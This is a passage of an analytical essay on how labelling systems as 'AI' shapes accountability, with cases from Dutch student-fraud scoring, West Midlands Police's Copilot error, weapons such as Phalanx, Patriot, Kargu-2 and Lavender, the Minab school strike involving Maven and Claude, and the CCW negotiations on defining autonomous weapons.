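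The Dutch student-finance agency, DUO, used an even shorter calculation to look for fraud. Students who live away from their parents get a larger grant, and some falsely claim to have moved out. From 2012, DUO gave each student a risk score based on type of education, age and distance from the parents' address. Vocational students, younger students and those living close to their parents scored higher. Staff used the scores to help choose which students to investigate with home visits.

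The factors did not include ethnicity, but students from migrant families more often take vocational courses and live near their parents, so DUO investigated them disproportionately. Journalists looked into the system after lawyers noticed that nearly all the accused students they represented had a migration background. DUO stopped using the score in 2023, and the education minister apologized in 2024. The government then promised to repay about €61 million to more than 10,000 students. The Dutch data protection authority found the score discriminatory and unlawful because DUO had no sound justification for its criteria.

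The scrutiny of DUO began with who was being accused, not with the type of software. Talk of algorithms probably helped the story spread, because the Netherlands had recently had a scandal in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare-benefit fraud, partly by using a self-learning risk model. That model would have counted as AI under the EU's definition, but DUO's points system and Robodebt's division almost certainly would not. A law limited to AI would therefore have treated the two Dutch agencies differently for similar discrimination.

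### Officials who said they did not use AI

In October 2025, West Midlands Police in England recommended barring supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match at Aston Villa in Birmingham. The city council's Safety Advisory Group agreed on 16 October. After strong public criticism, the police wrote a fuller report for another meeting on 24 October. The report stated that Maccabi's most recent match in the UK had been against West Ham United on 9 November 2023, but the two clubs had not played each other.

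The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) records what the chief constable, Craig Guildford, told Members of Parliament about the mistaken reference to a football match. On 1 December he blamed "social media scraping" and denied that anyone had used AI to search. On 6 January he said that his force did "not use AI" and that the match had come from a Google search. Six days later he wrote to correct this, explaining that it had come from Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant.

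The officer may well have thought of Copilot as a search engine, since it can search the web. But a conventional search returns pages the user can open and read, while Copilot writes its own sentences and can describe a match that never took place. Calling Copilot's output a search result makes it seem like something a person has published. The distinction is getting harder to draw, since Google now often puts an AI-written summary above its links.

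The police inspectorate's *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026) reports that Guildford told inspectors the force did not use AI for the report, but another interviewee said clearly that the match came from Copilot and called it "an AI hallucination". The Home Affairs Committee found that the use of Copilot was unauthorized and that nobody had told Guildford about it before he spoke on 6 January. It concluded that he had not intentionally misled MPs, but criticized his "remarkable lack of professional curiosity".

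Once the use of AI became public, it was easy to overstate its role in the ban. The National (2026) reported that Guildford blamed AI for erroneous evidence that had partly led to the ban, but the invented match can't have contributed, because it first appeared in the report written afterward. Copilot may still have contributed in other ways. The committee found that some false claims about disorder at Maccabi's 2024 match in Amsterdam came from a Copilot query, and that a police letter of 10 October, six days before the decision, included AI-gathered material.

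Cooke lists eight inaccuracies in the later report, and AI doesn't seem to explain them all. The police wrote that 5,000 officers had been deployed in Amsterdam. Dutch commanders told the inspectors that the number was 1,200, and that they had mentioned 5,000 only in connection with a match in Paris. The police also wrote that Maccabi fans had thrown people into a river, but the one case the Dutch police knew of was a Maccabi supporter being thrown into a canal. Cooke attributes the inaccuracies to confirmation bias, meaning officers too readily accepted claims that fitted what they already expected. Copilot quickly supplied such claims, which nobody checked.

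If Guildford had known about Copilot on 1 December, MPs could have asked six weeks earlier which other claims came from it. The match had been played before that date, so the false denial damaged the police's credibility but did not cause the ban. Guildford stepped down in January, and Coventry Observer's *Ex-West Midlands Police Chief Handed £57,800 on Departure* (2026) reports his payment. In August the Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC) said it was investigating the conduct of Guildford, three officers and a staff member.

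In early 2020 the Royal Canadian Mounted Police also wrongly told the country's privacy commissioner that it was not using Clearview AI, a service that matches a photo against billions of faces collected from the internet. The force soon admitted that officers had been using the service for months. In 2021 the commissioner found that the force could not satisfactorily account for most of its searches and that its use of the service broke federal privacy law. As in Birmingham, staff had adopted a tool before their superiors knew about it.

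This is a problem for public registers of algorithms, which depend on departments knowing and reporting which algorithms they use. The UK government said in early 2024 that central government departments would have to use its register. That November, *The Guardian* found that none had registered an AI system since the announcement, although departments were using them. Anyone who used the register to count government AI systems would have got a number that was far too low, without any official making a false statement.

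### Which decisions a rule should cover

No remedy in these eight cases came from a law about AI.

| System | How it produced its result | What brought the remedy |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Secret weighted sum | Constitutional appeal, leading to warnings for judges |
| Public Safety Assessment | Published points table | No court-ordered remedy; local policy limits its effect |
| PredPol | Crime rate fitted to past reports | Company closed |
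| Evolv | Electromagnetic scan with an adjustable alarm | Consumer protection law |
| Robodebt | Yearly income divided by 26 | Social security law and a class action |
| Dutch student check | Points for three facts | Data protection and equal treatment law |
| West Midlands Police | Text that Copilot wrote | Parliamentary and police inspections |
| Canadian police | Face matching by a trained model | Privacy law |

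However, general laws were often slow to stop these systems. Robodebt ran for more than four years, and DUO's score for more than ten. Australia's royal commission therefore recommended a legal framework for automation in government services and a body to audit automated decisions. It did not limit either proposal to AI, and a wronged claimant needs an explanation and an appeal whatever technique was used.

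The objection to regulating every automated decision is that governments run thousands of harmless programs. A parking office that doubles late fines already applies a rule anyone can read. If it also had to produce a risk assessment and an audit, it might go back to paper or fill in the forms without thinking. The SEC received this complaint when its 2023 proposal on trading apps covered ordinary spreadsheets.

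Case reports make that cost look smaller than it is because people investigate failures. A pension program that pays the right amount every month does not lead to a royal commission, and the lawyers who noticed a pattern among DUO's students would not have met the students whom a fairer system left alone. These eight cases also cannot show whether simple software or machine learning is more dangerous, since agencies have used far more simple software, and for far longer.

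Canada's federal government has tried to limit the regulatory burden without relying on a definition of AI. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers technology that assists or replaces an official's judgment, including plain rules and regressions. Departments answer a questionnaire about a system's possible effects, and their answers place it at one of four impact levels. Low-impact systems face few requirements, while high-impact ones need outside review and a human to make the final decision. A parking program would probably fall at the lowest level, and a program that claims thousands of dollars from poor people at a much higher one. Departments have been slow to publish their assessments, so the approach has not yet worked as well in practice as its design suggests it could.

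Even such a broad rule would miss some of the harm, because Copilot made no decision about Maccabi's supporters, and officers don't normally think of asking it a question as introducing an automated system. A duty to check and record the source of every factual claim would have been more useful in that case, and would also have caught the officer numbers that had nothing to do with AI.

Canada's directive tells departments to consult their lawyers when they start planning an automated system. Australian officials did that for Robodebt in 2014 and received correct advice. Such a duty could have helped only if somebody outside the department had seen the advice.

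## Case reports from weapons and targeting

One of the six programs compared under the AI statutes was a radar-guided naval gun that fires on fixed rules, and none of the statutes covered it. The US Navy has put such a gun, the Phalanx, on its ships since 1980. It can find, track and shoot at an incoming missile without an order from the crew, and could do so long before armies began to advertise AI.

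### Automatic weapons from before the AI boom

The Phalanx combines a rapid-firing cannon with two radars and a computer. One radar searches for objects. Using limits that people have set, the computer checks whether each object is approaching, whether its speed falls between a minimum and a maximum, and whether it could still turn enough to hit the ship. When an object meets every condition, the other radar tracks it and the gun turns toward it. In automatic mode, the gun fires as soon as the object comes within range. The radar also tracks the bullets so the computer can correct the aim. A missile flying at 300 meters per second covers the last 1.5 kilometers in five seconds, so the crew's decision to fire is effectively the decision to switch on automatic mode.

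Fixed rules can still surprise the people who rely on them. In October 1989 the USS El Paso fired its Phalanx at a target drone during an exercise off the American east coast. The gun hit the drone, then fired again at the falling wreckage. Some rounds struck the bridge of the USS Iwo Jima and killed an officer. None of the checks described above covers what lies behind the target.

The Harpy leaves even more to the software. Israel Aerospace Industries developed it in the 1980s as a small drone that hunts radars and explodes on them. A person chooses a search area and launches the drone, which circles the area, compares the radar signals it receives with a stored library, and dives on a source that matches. If the radar switches off, the drone can climb away and resume its search. Nobody approves the particular radar, and the people who launched the drone may not have known it existed. The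 drone also cannot detect whether the radar stands in an empty field or beside an apartment block. Comparing a signal with a library is closer to a database search than to machine learning.

Patriot, the US Army's air-defense missile system, killed three friendly airmen during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Its radar tracks objects, and its software uses each one's speed, height and path to classify it as an aircraft or a type of missile. The system also sends a coded radio signal that friendly aircraft should answer automatically. The operators then approve a launch or, in automatic mode, must step in to prevent one.

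On March 23 a Patriot unit shot down a British Tornado jet that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The British inquiry found that the jet's descent had matched Patriot's broad criteria for a missile that homes in on radars, and that the jet's identification equipment had probably failed. On April 2 another unit's screens showed a ballistic missile that did not exist. According to Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018), an officer ordered the launchers to "ready" as a precaution, and because the system was in automatic mode, it fired at once. The missiles killed Nathan White, a US Navy pilot.

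The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the Army had trained Patriot operators to trust the software. It also noted that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties while Patriot units engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, so friendly flights outnumbered real targets by more than 4,000 to one. The two shootdowns killed three people. One shootdown per 20,500 sorties would look excellent on a test range, but there were so many flights that even this low error rate led to deaths.

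All three weapons identified targets using rules that people had written. A treaty that restricted only machine learning would not cover these weapons, and diplomats have mostly tried to characterize autonomous weapons by function rather than by technique.

People disagree about whether to blame the machine even when nobody mentions AI. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, writes that the ship's Aegis combat system mislabeled the airliner as a fighter jet and that the crew deferred to it. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, writes that investigators blamed errors by overwhelmed personnel. The Navy's inquiry fits O'Connor's account better. Aegis correctly recorded the airliner climbing while crew members reported it descending,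 and an operator had probably linked the airliner to a signal from a different aircraft. But the large screens did not show changes in altitude, so a better display might have prevented the confusion.

### The drone in Libya

In March 2021 a UN panel of experts on Libya reported on fighting there the year before. Forces allied with the government had pursued the retreating troops of Khalifa Haftar, a rival commander, with drones and what the panel called lethal autonomous weapons systems "such as the STM Kargu-2". The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that carries an explosive charge and crashes into its target. The panel wrote that these weapons were programmed to attack without a data link to their operator, which gave them "a true 'fire, forget and find' capability".

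Journalists picked up the passage in late May. NPR's headline described "A Military Drone With A Mind Of Its Own", which repeats almost word for word a trait in Langer and colleagues' scale for human-likeness. The story spread as an account of the first time a machine had chosen to kill a person.

The panel had reported much less. It wrote that the convoys were "hunted down and remotely engaged", and "remotely" suggests that an operator took part in at least some of the attacks. Its sentence about data links describes how the weapons had been set up and does not mention any particular Kargu-2 picking its own victim. The panel also did not name anyone killed or injured by a Kargu-2 or publish a flight log.

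The phrase about data links could also describe several kinds of autonomy. Without a link, a drone may fly to fixed coordinates, keep its camera locked on a truck that an operator selected before the signal dropped, or search an area and select a truck or a person by itself. Only the last would justify the headlines, and the panel didn't explain how it had ruled out the others.

STM, the manufacturer, denied the story. Its chief executive told *Nikkei Asia* that the drone cannot select and attack a target unless an operator presses a button, and that it uses AI to navigate and to tell people, animals and vehicles apart. The company had an obvious reason to deny the story, and it had earlier advertised the drone's onboard machine learning and real-time image processing. Arms companies benefit from the AI label when selling to buyers but may prefer to drop it when speaking to reporters. Neither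 STM's denial nor its advertising can show what operators in Libya did with the weapon.

More than five years later, the public evidence supports the claim that fighters in Libya had a weapon with some autonomous functions, but doesn't establish that it attacked anyone without an operator's choice. If the weapon did, the attack would be new because software selected people or vehicles rather than radars, which the Harpy had been able to select for about 30 years.

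### "Simply a database"

By contrast, journalists described Lavender, an Israeli military system used in Gaza, as using machine learning, and the army denied this.

In April 2024 the magazines +972 and Local Call published the accounts of six Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said that the Lavender system had learned from data on known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and then rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 by how likely they were to be militants. Being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant or changing phones often could raise a person's rating. Commanders chose the rating above which a man became a suspect, which determined the length of the list of suspects.

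At one stage the list reached 37,000 people, as Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) also reports. The officers told +972 that the army had checked a sample of several hundred and found Lavender was right about 90% of the time. If that held for the whole list, about 3,700 people on it had little or no connection to either group. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and added nothing "apart from being a stamp of approval". At that speed, one person could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours.

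The army replied that it does not use an AI system to identify terrorists or to predict whether somebody is one. It said that what reporters called a system was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives it could attack. It also said analysts had to examine each target independently.

The two accounts are partly compatible, because a database can have a column that holds a model's score. But the army denied making such predictions at all, and one of its own officers had described doing so in a lecture in Tel Aviv in early 2023. The officer, who headed the AI center at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, said his team had used machine learning to find people who resembled known members of Hamas, and that the army had used the tool in the 2021 fighting in Gaza. The lecture makes the army's denial hard to accept in full, though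 it doesn't prove that the tool was Lavender or that officers used it in the way +972 describes.

The Israeli army has been much more willing to use the term "AI" for the Gospel, a system that recommends buildings and other structures to bomb. In November 2023 it advertised the Gospel on its website as a way to produce targets quickly with AI. A trained model that identifies buildings may be technically similar to one that identifies men, so the difference in labeling probably has more to do with how each would sound in court or in a newspaper than with the technology.

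What a military lawyer has to check depends on which of the two descriptions of Lavender is correct. The law of armed conflict requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. If an entry comes from a database of intelligence reports, the lawyer can ask who wrote the report, when, and whether the man in it is the man the army is about to bomb. If the entry is a rating, there may be no report that calls him a militant. The lawyer would then need to know the error rate, how the army chose the cutoff, and what other evidence supports the attack. Twenty seconds, which might be enough to match a phone number to a file, isn't enough to test a statistical inference about a stranger.

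The description could also affect whether lawyers review the system before anyone uses it, because an office that believes it is buying a database has little reason to ask whether it needs a legal review. Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states that have joined it to check whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be lawful. Israel hasn't joined the protocol, and lawyers disagree about whether it covers decision-support systems.

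Some of the worst decisions the officers described had nothing to do with how Lavender worked. They told +972 that in the first weeks of the war, commanders allowed strikes expected to kill 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant. If so, a perfectly accurate list would still have led to those deaths.

### Minab, from February to November

On the morning of February 28, 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026) counts at least 157 dead, most of them children. Other counts range from 156 to about 180. The school stood beside a Revolutionary Guard naval base and had once been part of the base.

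People began to suspect AI within days of the bombing. The US military was using the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform made by Palantir that included Anthropic's language model, Claude. The Pentagon and Anthropic had just quarreled in public over military uses of Claude. Futurism cited reports that the military was using Claude to select targets in Iran, and noted that the Pentagon would not say whether AI had played a role in the school bombing. By March 8, the Philadelphia Inquirer column *AI error or not, Iran school bombing is a permanent stain* (2026) was already complaining that the debate about AI obscured the guilt of people.

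The first account from inside the investigation came on March 11. *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* (Barnes, Schmitt and colleagues, *New York Times*) reported that officers at Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, had created the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data that still labeled the school as a military target. Investigators had considered whether AI models or other software were at fault, but officials thought new technology was an unlikely cause.

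On the same day, The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) reported that Maven had suggested targets for the campaign, issued coordinates and ranked the targets by importance. The article did not establish that Maven had suggested the school. A former senior defense official cautioned against assuming that it had, because the US had been drawing up targets in Iran for decades and the site had probably been on a list already.

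A week later, the blame had shifted to people. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) cited former military officials who said that analysts had failed to notice changes in satellite images or to add public information about the school to the database. He argued that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, since comparing the images more closely or searching the internet could have revealed the school. Reuters had found it in Iranian business listings.

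That version was also incomplete. The *Los Angeles Times* later reported that an analyst had noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that the tool had no link to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders. The analyst had therefore got the most important fact right, and the two unconnected systems were ordinary software.

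Bloomberg brought AI back into the story on September 19 with an investigation citing officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review, who pointed to flawed intelligence, outdated images and overreliance on AI. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarizes Bloomberg's account. Military records still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and Maven then included it among the sites recommended for attack on the first day. Some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Specialists in preventing civilian harm never assessed the site, which Bloomberg linked partly to staff cuts. Bloomberg did not report that Maven had ordered or carried out the strike.

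Within a day, one newsletter had simplified this into the headline *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026). The article itself describes three failures, only one of which involves AI. The Pentagon as an institution had not blamed anything, because it had not published its review, and O'Connor reported on November 26 that it still had not.

### The database, Maven and Claude

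Much of the argument about Minab treats three pieces of software as one.

| Component | What it does | Kind of software | Reported role at Minab | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target database | Stores thousands of sites, each with a reference number | Database from the 1980s that depends heavily on manual entry | Listed the school as a military site | Why reviewers never corrected it |
| Maven Smart System | Combines records, images and signals, and suggests and ranks targets | Ordinary data software together with machine learning, such as image recognition | Recommended the site | Whether a trained model affected the recommendation |
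| Claude | Scans and summarizes documents inside Maven | Large language model | None established | Whether it processed anything about the site |

The middle row is the hardest to judge. "Maven recommended the site" could mean that a trained model examined images and picked out a building. It could also mean that Maven found a Revolutionary Guard facility in the database and put it near the top of a sorted list, which a rule-based program could do. heise's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* relays an analysis closer to the second reading, in which Maven carried over the wrong classification and nobody checked it. Albergotti reported that the military used AI mostly for unknown or moving targets, while planners would have selected the Minab compound in advance. Bloomberg's account is compatible with this, since Maven could have recommended a site that was already on the planners' list.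 But then "overreliance on AI" would partly mean overreliance on a 1980s database displayed in modern software.

Accounts differ on Claude's role in targeting. The Decoder writes that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Barnes and colleagues write that it doesn't directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. A source close to Anthropic told Channel 4 News' *Inside Anthropic's battle with the Pentagon* that Claude did not draw up target lists, though such a source has an interest in saying so. Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) describes commanders using the combined system to generate lists by category and rank them. People may be crediting Claude with work that Maven did, or the reverse, and outsiders can't tell which without the Pentagon's records.

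The Post could not establish who approved the school as a target. The Decoder reports that Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but that it is unclear whether the command carried out target vetting, an optional check on the intelligence behind each target.

### Why neither culprit is enough

Crootof wants to blame the Pentagon's decision-making process, and a little arithmetic helps to explain why. Suppose a military plans to strike *N* sites, a share *s* of them have out-of-date records, and reviewers catch a share *c* of those. Then

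expected wrong strikes = N × s × (1 − c)

In a hypothetical case with 200 sites, 1% of them out of date, and reviewers who catch 90% of the errors, the expected number of wrong strikes is 0.2. If better software raises the number of sites to 1,000 and hurried reviewers catch only half of the errors, the expected number rises to 5. Wrong strikes could therefore become 25 times as common even though the records are no worse and no model has misread an image. The effects of stale records, speed and weak review multiply, so dividing the blame between AI and humans makes little sense.

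Something like this may have happened in Iran. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. EconoTimes reports that Maven cut the time spent on target lists from hours to minutes. Erfan, also drawing on Bloomberg, writes that Central Command's team for limiting civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one. Nobody has published the number of out-of-date records or the share that reviewers caught, so the size of each effect is unknown.

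Blaming AI suggests that the remedy is to replace the model or ban it. The Pentagon was already replacing Claude for unrelated reasons, but a different language model would not have taken the school off the list. American forces have made this kind of mistake without AI. In 1999 they bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people, because the CIA had used old maps and misidentified the building as the headquarters of an arms agency. Barnes and colleagues quote George Tenet, then the CIA's director, telling Congress that "database maintenance" had suffered as the workforce was spread thin.

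Blaming humans suggests that analysts need better training, but it misses how software can change what people check. According to Erfan, some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". Staff who wrongly expect the software to catch errors may check less carefully themselves. The AI label may have encouraged that expectation, but no one has shown that it did. Volunteers studied by Langer and colleagues did not think "artificial intelligence" was any more competent than a "computer program". A long record of useful results from Maven could have created the same expectation, whatever the software was called.

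The military has responded by adding more AI. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports dozens of changes to Maven, which can now flag anomalies and help analysts judge whether a building has a civilian use. Central Command has also tightened its checks before strikes. In the formula, these changes should raise *c*. But Maven still can't correct the official database, so *s* will stay the same unless people update the records. The response makes reasonable sense if the main problem was that nobody compared an old record with a new photograph, but it would seem absurd to a planner who had heard only that AI caused the disaster.

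The same questions help in judging a foreign army. A report that a rival has adopted "AI targeting" is little help in predicting how many civilians it will hit by mistake or how fast it can fight. It would help more to know how old its target records are, how many targets it approves each day, and how long a reviewer spends on each. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that no one checks the results afterward, whether a person or a machine made the decision.

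Armies may be unable to say whether AI was involved in a strike. In February 2024 an American airstrike in Iraq killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. US forces hit more than 85 targets that night, and Central Command's chief technology officer said that machine learning had helped to identify the targets. When Airwars and *The Independent* asked about al-Rawi's death, a spokesperson first said there was no indication of AI at any point in the targeting, then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was among those the officer had described. Airwars notes that the military's reviews of civilian deaths haven't so far examined the technology used to choose the target. Until they do, an incident database that sorts strikes into AI and non-AI will depend largely on statements made to reporters.

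### What the label got Congress to ask

The AI label, though possibly vague, gave legislators a reason to ask precise questions. On March 12, more than 120 Democratic members of Congress, including Jacobs, Ansari and Crow, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. According to Common Dreams, they asked whether the military had used AI, including Maven, to identify the school, and if so, "did a human verify the accuracy of this target?" Their questions separated the software's recommendation from the human check, which most headlines did not do.

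Other letters asked questions that didn't depend on the word "AI". One published by the Office of Rep. Scholten asked about "automated or AI-enabled targeting systems", which would include a plain sorting program, and about staffing for the prevention of civilian harm. In a letter published by the Office of Sen. Peters (2026), senators asked what weapons and systems the military had used, what it had intended to hit, and at what level the strike had been authorized. An answer to that letter would reveal Maven's role whether or not anyone called it AI.

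It is hard to know how much the label added. Crootof lists two earlier American strikes in Afghanistan, on a medical facility in 2015 and on a family in Kabul in 2021, that the military also described as tragic errors. Both caused public outrage without any talk of AI, and the deaths of many children at a school would have drawn questions in any case. But if nobody had suspected AI in the first days, the questions about Maven would probably have come later, or not at all. The suspicion was useful even though people first suspected Claude, and there is still no good evidence for that.

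Congress has received little in return. Lawmakers say that the investigating officer submitted a first version of the report in April and that Central Command has held it since, according to Egypt Independent. *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (Bloomberg Government, May 19, 2026) quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, as saying the inquiry was "coming to an end." In July, lawmakers publicly demanded the findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Bloomberg reported in October that senior officials planned to hold the report until after the November 3 midterm elections. The elections have passed, and the Pentagon still hasn't published what Maven recommended or who checked it.

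## The negotiating record on autonomous weapons and AI treaties

Diplomats in Geneva have drafted a definition of lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) that doesn't contain the word "AI", though news reports often say they are discussing "AI weapons". They meet under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with protocols on weapons such as mines and incendiary bombs. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. From 2024 to 2026 a Group of Governmental Experts, open to every member, worked on "elements of an instrument" for LAWS. Its mandate left open whether that instrument would be a binding treaty.

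The delegates deliberately left AI out of their definition of autonomous weapons. On August 31, 2026, the first day of the group's last session, Chile's delegate stressed that the definition was not limited to systems that include AI, and Sweden and France praised it for being neutral about technology, according to the machine-generated transcript in *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (United Nations, 2026). In January, the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, had told observers that he cut a reference to AI models from a clause on bias because he wanted states to consider bias in other systems too, not because he wanted to exempt AI models (Acheson, 2026, *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*). His draft mentioned machine learning only in a measure to stop weapons from changing their own mission limits, so whether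 a weapon used machine learning did not affect whether the draft covered it.

### What changed in nine months

GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) contains the chair's draft of December 18, 2025. The new definition is in paragraph 25 of the group's final report, adopted on September 4, 2026. Diplomats call the definition a "characterization" because they expect to revise it.

| Subject | December 2025 draft | September 2026 report |
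|---|---|---|
| Link between the parts | A "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and other components | A combination of weapons and other components "operating together" |
| Test | It "can identify, select, and engage a target" | It "is capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" |
| Death | Only in the name "lethal"; a separate clause keeps a LAWS in scope when a particular use kills nobody | "in a way that results in loss of life", with a separate clause on effects |
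| Missing human role | No intervention by an operator "in the execution of these tasks" | No intervention by "a human being operating the system" |
| Targets set in advance | Setting a target's parameters doesn't take a system out of scope | The same, but a system is out if the people behind an attack choose the specific target or group |

The link between the parts determines how much equipment counts as the weapon. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the international lawyer Aurel Sari gives the example of a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The battery can fire without the data, so the two are not functionally integrated, but they could be said to operate together. In a modern network, one sensor may spot a target, another may confirm it, and whichever launcher is nearest may fire. Sari concludes that under the new wording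 it may not be possible to say in advance which combination is the weapon.

The chair said that "operate together" meant the same as "functionally integrated" and was easier to understand in different languages. Israel had complained that "functionally integrated" might include outside components, and it welcomed the new phrase as addressing several of its concerns, according to the United Nations transcript of September 1. Israel and Sari apparently interpreted the change in opposite ways, which will matter if the phrase becomes law.

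"Can" and "is capable of" mean nearly the same thing in ordinary English. Choosing this wording mattered mainly because it kept out language about design. India and Israel wanted "designed to", and China wanted to specify that LAWS are designed to kill people. Norway objected that design intent is hard to prove, since most weapons are designed to produce a physical effect that can serve different purposes. The CCW's protocol on incendiary weapons shows the difficulty. It covers munitions "primarily designed" to set fires or burn people, so states have argued that it excludes white phosphorus shells made for smoke, although these can burn people badly.

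Hours before the group adopted its report, in den Bosch stated for the record that the test does not depend on a system's purpose or primary function, according to the United Nations transcript. "What matters is what a system is capable of doing," he said. A manufacturer therefore could not avoid the definition by marketing an armed robot as a guard or an anti-drone system if it could also find and kill people by itself. Sari points out that under a literal reading of this broad definition, a sensor or data-processing program might count as part of a weapon just because it could supply data to one. A state might then have to give it the legal review that Article 36 requires for new weapons.

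Delegates had argued for years about lethality. Russia wanted the main sentence to refer to "causing death to a person" because it thought the group's mandate did not cover attacks that only damage infrastructure. Norway replied that nobody could then tell whether a weapon was a LAWS until someone fired it. According to the United Nations transcript of the August 31 afternoon meeting, Panama asked whether a weapon would fall out of scope if it caused a civilian to lose a limb rather than die.

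The final phrase about loss of life may favor Russia less than it appears to, because the chair, in den Bosch, recorded that "is capable of" also governs the manner of engagement and that the clause on effects belongs to the same package. On his reading, a drone that can kill people is still a LAWS when it destroys an empty truck, while a device that can only catch other drones in a net is probably not one. A state could still insist on the plain words of paragraph 25, because his explanation is in the meeting record and not in the paragraph itself.

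The exclusion for targets that people choose is the change that most clearly narrows the definition, and Norway called an earlier version of the revised definition "a marked step back". Pakistan feared that the exclusion would cancel the sentence before it, since soldiers usually define groups by their characteristics. If "all tanks in this valley" were a specific group, a drone sent to hunt them would fall outside the definition. The chair answered that a specific group means one the attackers themselves have identified, such as a particular formation. If they name only a class and the system decides which members to attack, the definition still covers the system.

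Even that leaves some cases unclear. Norway's delegate said that a convoy moving down a certain road would be a specific group, but enemy combatants A, B and C in different parts of the battlefield would not. The chair's later wording, a grouping that the personnel "have themselves determined", might well include three named people. A drone that searches for them by face could therefore meet the definition under Norway's interpretation but not under the chair's wording.

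### Five systems under both texts

The Phalanx gun and the Harpy drone find targets with rules that people wrote, as the last section described, but neither text would exclude them for lacking AI.

| System | December 2025 draft | September 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Phalanx-type gun in automatic mode | In | In, unless the crew has singled out a particular group of missiles |
| Loitering munition | In if it picks its own target; unclear if a person picked it | In if it picks its own target; generally out if a person picked it |
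| Sensor-triggered mine | Unclear | Unclear |
| Targeting database | Out | Out by itself; possibly a component if it feeds an autonomous weapon |
| Battle-management network | In if it can attack without a person and the weapons depend on it | In if it can attack without a person; unclear which parts count |

The gun's crew sets limits on speed and direction but does not choose which missile to target, which counts as setting parameters under both texts. Czechia wanted to avoid a reading that automatically covers air and missile defense and vehicle protection systems, because they have to respond to incoming objects very quickly. Norway acknowledged that some governments wanted to exclude such guns, but thought including them would do no harm, since the definition imposes no duties and the guns raise few concerns about human control.

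I think Norway has the better argument, as long as the resulting duties are sensible. An exception for "defensive" systems would also cover new products such as Bullfrog, which tracks drones and automatically aims firearms at them. The US Marine Corps selected it in July 2026, according to JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026). An exception based on purpose would bring back the problem with "designed to", because manufacturers would have a reason to call their guns defensive. There are also many old weapons. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), by the Swedish peace research institute SIPRI, covers air defenses, vehicle protection systems, sentry guns, guided munitions and loitering weapons.

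Some loitering munitions choose their own targets, while others attack targets chosen by an operator. The Kargu-2 drones reported in Libya would fall under the September definition only if they chose their own targets. Applying the definition to them would require evidence of who chose the targets, which the journalists also needed and did not have.

Brazil worried that a drone given one specific target might search for hours or days, while the target moved next to a school or stopped being a military objective. It proposed that people must also determine "the time and circumstances of the engagement" before a system could qualify for the exclusion. In den Bosch tried a shorter version, "the moment of engagement". China objected that operators of passively activated weapons, which have existed since the First World War, never know the exact moment in advance. Singapore suggested "anticipated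 circumstances", since nobody can determine the weather or an enemy's movements.

China's objection raises the question of whether the definition covers mines. A simple mine engages whoever steps on it with enough weight, but it's a stretch to say that it identifies or selects them. A naval mine that detects the sound of a particular class of ship comes much closer, and resembles the Harpy, which detects radars. In December the chair put "identify" back into the definition alongside "select" and "engage", and some observers warned Acheson's meeting that this would narrow it. The word makes it easier to argue that the definition excludes pressure mines.

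China wanted to exclude weapons that have existed for a long time and that international law already regulates. Mines fit both descriptions, since the CCW has a protocol on them and a separate 1997 treaty bans antipersonnel mines for its member states. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wanted almost the opposite emphasis. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed banning any LAWS that the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person can trigger. This wording is close to that of the 1997 treaty and would cover a robot gun that fires at any moving person, whether a tripwire or a neural network detects them.

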